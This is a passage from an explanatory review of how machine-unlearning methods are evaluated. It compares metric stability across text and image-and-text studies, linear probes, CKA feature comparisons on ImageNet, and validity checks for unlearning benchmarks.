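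The researchers excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness, and models that the metric in question did not classify as unlearned. Both exclusions are sensible, since nobody would deploy a ruined model or conclude that a model had forgotten the data when the metric indicated otherwise. But because of the second exclusion, they tested each metric on a different set of models, so part of the difference between two metrics' stability scores may come from the models.

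### A second test bed gives different answers

In *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a larger model that answers questions about images. They again trained groups of models with and without the facts to be forgotten, using MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark built on profiles of invented people.

| Metric | Separation, text models | Separation, image-and-text models | Quantization, image-and-text models | Relearning, image-and-text models |
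|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | – | 0.991 | 0.900 | 0.727 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.789 |
| BLEU (overlap of word sequences) | – | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.964 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Membership attack based on loss | 0.93 | 0.813 | 0.988 | 0.703 |
| Classification accuracy | – | 0.604 | 0.978 | 0.930 |

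Classification accuracy, the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, barely separates models with the facts from models without them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic separates them almost perfectly, but it has an advantage because it measures the distance from a model trained only on the retain set, and the group without the facts includes such models.

The two studies share seven metrics but rank them quite differently, with a rank correlation of about −0.3 between their separation scores. ROUGE, for example, has the lowest separation of the seven on the text models and the second highest on the image-and-text models. With so few metrics, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance, but it gives no support for assuming that a ranking from one test bed applies to the other.

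Part of the reason may be how the researchers varied the training text. Dorna and colleagues reworded the answers, while Chen and colleagues reworded the questions and, in another version, expanded the answers. Rewording only the question leaves the answer unchanged, which makes the test easier for metrics that depend on wording.

The two studies' quantization scores differ most for the loss-based membership attack, which has a stability of 0.48 in the first study and 0.99 in the second. These numbers are on different scales. The second study, by Chen and colleagues, uses a score that rises with forgetting and divides its value after quantization by its value before. If a knowledge score doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, the first study's formula gives 0.50, while the second's gives 0.98 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.99. Real scores are probably not that low, so the scale is unlikely to explain the whole difference.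 The first study also tested quantization only on models unlearned with a low learning rate, where rounding the weights is most likely to undo the changes.

The relearning formulas do match, but the studies still disagree. The truth ratio scores 0.43 on the text models and 0.992 on the image-and-text models. One likely reason is that the image-and-text model had little to forget. Before unlearning, it correctly filled in 13.5% of the blanks in forget-set sentences, compared with 12.5% for the model trained only on the retain set. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 38.8%, compared with 36.7%. If a model never learned the facts well, neither quantization nor relearning can reveal much leftover knowledge, and nearly every metric will look stable.

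The same problem affects the combined forget score that Chen and colleagues use to compare unlearning methods. The model before unlearning scores 0.687, and the model that never saw the forget set scores 0.696. The score averages five parts, and only answer probability rates the second model as knowing less. The other four (task accuracy, the truth ratio and two distances from a retain-only reference) rate it as knowing slightly more.

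GradDiff has the highest forget score, 0.781, which is 0.085 above the retrained model. This gap can't be read as better unlearning, because nearly all of the forgetting that retraining achieves adds only 0.009 to the score. Plain gradient ascent scores 0.774 and has the best robustness score of the ten methods, 0.881. It gets every forget-set question wrong, along with nearly every other question, so it has little left for a stress test to recover. Chen and colleagues warn that this robustness may reflect a general inability to answer.

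### Relearning time

Stress tests can also be used to evaluate an unlearning method directly. Golatkar and colleagues measured *relearning time*, the number of further training epochs a model needs to perform well on the forget set again. A model that recovers quickly may still contain information that its outputs no longer show. Unlike loss or accuracy, relearning time can therefore distinguish a change to the last layer from a deeper one.

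A model can relearn forgotten data quickly even if no knowledge of it survived unlearning, because a network that has seen thousands of other animals needs few examples to learn a new one. If the original model reaches the target performance in one epoch, the unlearned model in two and a model retrained without the forget set in ten, something probably survived unlearning. If the retrained model also needs two, relearning time gives no evidence that anything did. The result depends on the learning rate and the target performance, so the retrained model has to go through the same procedure as the unlearned one.

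*An Illusion of Unlearning?* argues that relearning time is an unsuitable metric because models recover their performance on forgotten data so easily. This objection is strongest when researchers measure relearning time in whole epochs, since two very different models may both recover within the first epoch. Measuring accuracy every few training steps would give a finer comparison.

### Linear probes

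A *linear probe* restricts relearning to one layer. The researcher freezes the network's internal features, trains a new last layer on all the classes, including the forgotten one, and measures its accuracy on that class. High accuracy means the features still distinguish the class from the others. A related check, *nearest-centre classification*, requires no training. It averages the features of each class and assigns every image to the class with the closest average.

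*An Illusion of Unlearning?* applies both checks after removing one class from a ResNet-18. The figures are percentages of images from the removed class that each check classifies correctly:

| Model or method | CIFAR-10, model's own output | CIFAR-10, linear probe | CIFAR-10, nearest centre | CIFAR-100, model's own output | CIFAR-100, linear probe | CIFAR-100, nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
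| Original model | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| **Retrained model** | **0** | **77.4** | **47.1** | **0** | **85.2** | **70.4** |
| Training on random labels | 0 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 0 | 79.0 | 87.2 |
| SalUn | 0 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 0 | 77.8 | 85.6 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 74.8 | 55.3 | 0.2 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 0 | 67.1 | 52.0 | 0 | 67.2 | 41.4 |

A probe can find the removed class even in a model retrained without it, with 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Features that tell ships from birds also help to recognise aeroplanes. On CIFAR-100, the probe does better on the retrained model than on the original one, so recovering the class is not evidence that a model retains information from the removed data. Without the retrained model for comparison, the probe results would suggest that every unlearning method had failed.

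Compared with this baseline, SalUn and training on random labels still do poorly on CIFAR-10. Both leave probe accuracy about 15 points above the retrained model's, and the nearest-centre gaps are more than twice as large. SCRUB and NegGrad+ score slightly above the retrained model on one check and below it on the other. On CIFAR-100, the two checks give opposite results for training on random labels. Accuracy is 6 points below the retrained model's with a probe but 17 points above it with nearest centres. A single probe is therefore not enough to determine whether a method erased a class.

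The learning curves for training on random labels show the model's own accuracy on the removed class falling to almost zero within a few steps, while probe accuracy hardly moved. The last layer has a weight vector for each class, which normally points in the same direction as that class's average features. After unlearning, the two stayed aligned for the retained classes but not for the removed one. For an idealised network with fixed, evenly spaced class averages, the paper proves that NegGrad turns the removed class's weight vector to point directly away from that class's features. The model then never picks the class, though its features are as informative as before.

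The paper proposes fixing each class's last-layer weights to its average features, so that an unlearning method has to change the features themselves. It treats lower probe accuracy as better, even below the retrained model's level, and says its modified methods consistently score below it. On CIFAR-10, however, the change only lowers random labelling's probe accuracy from 92.5% to 85.7%, which is still above the retrained model's 77.4%. With the change, the model also labels 80.7% of the removed class correctly again, which defeats the purpose of removing it. A modified version of another method, UNSIR, suppresses the class much more, with 12.9% accuracy at the output and 31.2% under the probe, but neither modified method matches retraining.

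Probes have worked less well on language models. Dorna and colleagues read predictions from a middle layer, but the scores were low for every metric and showed no clear pattern, so they left probing out of their ranking. Chen and colleagues found that probes recovered almost nothing even from the model before unlearning. That model's forgetting scores at two layers were 0.993 and 0.996, compared with 0.984 and 0.993 for the retain-only model. If a probe can't detect knowledge in a model that has it, the probe fails the basic control, and a good score after unlearning doesn't show that the model has forgotten.

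### Comparing features on a larger scale

A probe looks for one class. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, instead compare the whole arrangement of features in two models. They removed 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million images, and used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). For each model, CKA starts from a table of how similar its features are for every pair of images. If K and L are the two tables,

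CKA = HSIC(K, L) ÷ √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC measures how strongly the two tables vary together. CKA is 1 if both models treat the same pairs of images as similar, and it doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units, which causes trouble for distances between weights.

The table compares CKA on Office-Home, a separate set of pictures of everyday objects, with the gap from the retrained model, averaged over four accuracies. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each forgotten image its most probable retained label. DUCK moves the features of forgotten images towards the nearest wrong class.

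| Model or method | Average accuracy gap (points) | CKA with the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.1 | 0.898 |
| DUCK | 1.1 | 0.907 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.6 | 0.916 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.2 | 0.856 |
| SCRUB | 5.2 | 0.689 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 6.1 | 0.876 |
| Training on random labels | 34.3 | 0.063 |

Models unlearned with DUCK or pseudo-labelling almost match the retrained model's accuracies, but their features are hardly closer to the retrained model's than the original model's were. Kim and colleagues also find that every method they tested leaves features more like the original model's than the retrained model's. They conclude that current methods mostly adjust the last layer or badly damage the features. The damage is clear for random labels, where accuracy on the retain set also fell from 80.1% to 14.3%.

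The first part needs another baseline, the CKA between two models retrained with different seeds, which the paper doesn't report. The original model already has a CKA of 0.898 with the retrained one. If two retrained models also had a CKA of about 0.9, the original model's features would be as close to the retrained model's as a second retrained model's are, and CKA could not show that they contain anything left to erase. An unlearned model also starts from the original weights, so it can stay close to the original for reasons unrelated to the forget set.

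Kim and colleagues partly address this by choosing forget sets that make the two references differ more. Random ImageNet classes usually have close relatives among the retained ones, so a retrained model learns similar features anyway. The researchers therefore also removed the classes most similar to those in the comparison dataset. For Office-Home, for example, they removed the classes closest to everyday objects. This lowered the CKA between the original and retrained models. When they removed 300 classes instead of 100, the output scores of DUCK and pseudo-labelling hardly changed, but their feature scores fell. This is better evidence than the random-class result that these two methods leave the features unchanged.

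The approach suits the removal of whole classes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removing a single example would hardly change the overall arrangement of features, so CKA is too insensitive to check an individual deletion request.

### Checking the experiment before the score

A sound metric can still give a meaningless result if the experiment is faulty. Khan and colleagues therefore put three checks, which they call validity gates, before any unlearning score:

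1. **The data.** The original model's forget accuracy must exceed the retrained model's by at least 15 percentage points, their retain accuracies must differ by no more than 3 points, and no forget-set question may have a duplicate in the retain set.
2. **The scoring.** The scoring rule must give right answers clearly higher marks than wrong ones.
3. **The code.** Training must do what the researchers intended, which they test by adding known bugs and looking at the effect.

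MLLMU-Bench, the benchmark behind the image-and-text results above, fails the first gate. With Khan and colleagues' training recipe, the original model answers 18.9% of the forget-set questions correctly and the retrained model 6.2%, a gap of 12.7 points. The 15-point threshold is a choice, and the benchmark would pass with a threshold of 12. But the original model's low accuracy is a problem at any threshold. With 100 questions, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so only about three standard errors separate no forgetting from full forgetting. The smaller gaps that Chen and colleagues report with a different training recipe would fail by much more.

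The usual random split doesn't work for MMBench because the benchmark contains duplicates. Its 4,377 rows contain only 1,175 different questions, each repeated with the answer options in a different order. A random split leaves copies of about half the forget-set questions in the retain set, so the model keeps training on questions it is supposed to forget. Khan and colleagues kept the benchmark but removed the duplicates.

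When the researchers checked their scoring, they found a faulty rule that accepts an answer if the correct letter appears anywhere in it. With the answer options left out of the prompt, an untrained model scored 0.87 on MMBench under this rule, and it still scored 0.84 when the researchers checked for wrong letters instead. The rule shrank the memorisation gap from 18 points to 4 on MMBench and to −1 on ScienceQA, so the same models that passed the first gate would have failed it under this rule.

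The coding errors were just as hard to notice. In a correct run on ScienceQA, training raised accuracy on the forget set by 31 points more than on unseen questions. Training for only one epoch reduced this difference to 2 points, and computing the loss on the question as well as the answer reduced it to −4, yet both runs finished without an error message. Two other suspected bugs had no effect, so the check can also rule out suspected problems in a pipeline.

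A metric can pass the gates and still be unreliable. Khan and colleagues doubled the distance between a membership attack's accuracy and 50%, so 0 means the attack does no better than guessing. Papers usually treat lower values as better. With one model on MMBench, the value was 0.01 before unlearning and 0.19 for the retrained model. The original model therefore scored better on forgetting than the retrained model, even though only the original was trained on the forget set. Across all settings, the score had no clear relationship with distance from the retrained model's accuracies.

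Another test changed a conclusion about whether models had forgotten. The researchers trained models with the answer options in varying orders, applied unlearning to some ScienceQA questions, and then reordered the options again. The unlearned models then correctly answered 25% of the questions they had apparently forgotten, compared with 6% for the retrained model. These figures presumably cover only questions that a model had got wrong in the earlier order, since the retrained model answers 82% of the forget set correctly overall. Some answers will change from wrong to right by luck, so the 25% is informative only when compared with the 6%.

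### How the metric changes the winner

Whether two metrics agree can depend on the strength of the unlearning update. Khan and colleagues ranked six methods once by forget accuracy, where lower is better, and once by how close their forget and retain accuracies were to the retrained model's. At the lowest of three learning rates, the two rankings were nearly the same, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.96 on two benchmarks. At the highest, the rankings were fully reversed on one benchmark (−1.00) and nearly reversed on the other (−0.87). Training on random labels had the lowest forget accuracy at every rate, but at the highest rate its forget accuracy fell below the retrained model's, and it was the furthest from retraining overall.

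Methods can also rank differently when evaluations examine features as well as outputs. In the ImageNet tests of Kim and colleagues, plain fine-tuning ranks sixth of nine methods on how close its accuracies are to the retrained model's, but third on a score that combines CKA with how useful the features are for other tasks. *MUBox* (2025), a platform for comparing 23 unlearning methods on 11 metrics, concludes that no single metric measures forgetting, efficiency and how well the model stays useful.

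The most extreme reversal is in Dorna and colleagues' comparison of eight methods on TOFU. Leaving privacy out of the overall ranking moves GradDiff from last place to first, with a score of 0.87, and SimNPO from first to sixth, with 0.48. The retrained model would score only 0.47 by the same calculation. Unlike the memorisation score, the privacy score penalises over-forgetting, because it measures how close a model is to the retrained one under four membership attacks.

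GradDiff's last place in the full ranking may also be partly due to how the researchers chose its settings. They tried 27 combinations for each method and kept the one with the best mix of memorisation and usefulness. They left out the privacy score because calculating it requires a retrained model, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. This choice favours settings that forget too much, which the final ranking then penalises. GradDiff might have ranked higher with milder settings, but the selection rule would have excluded them.
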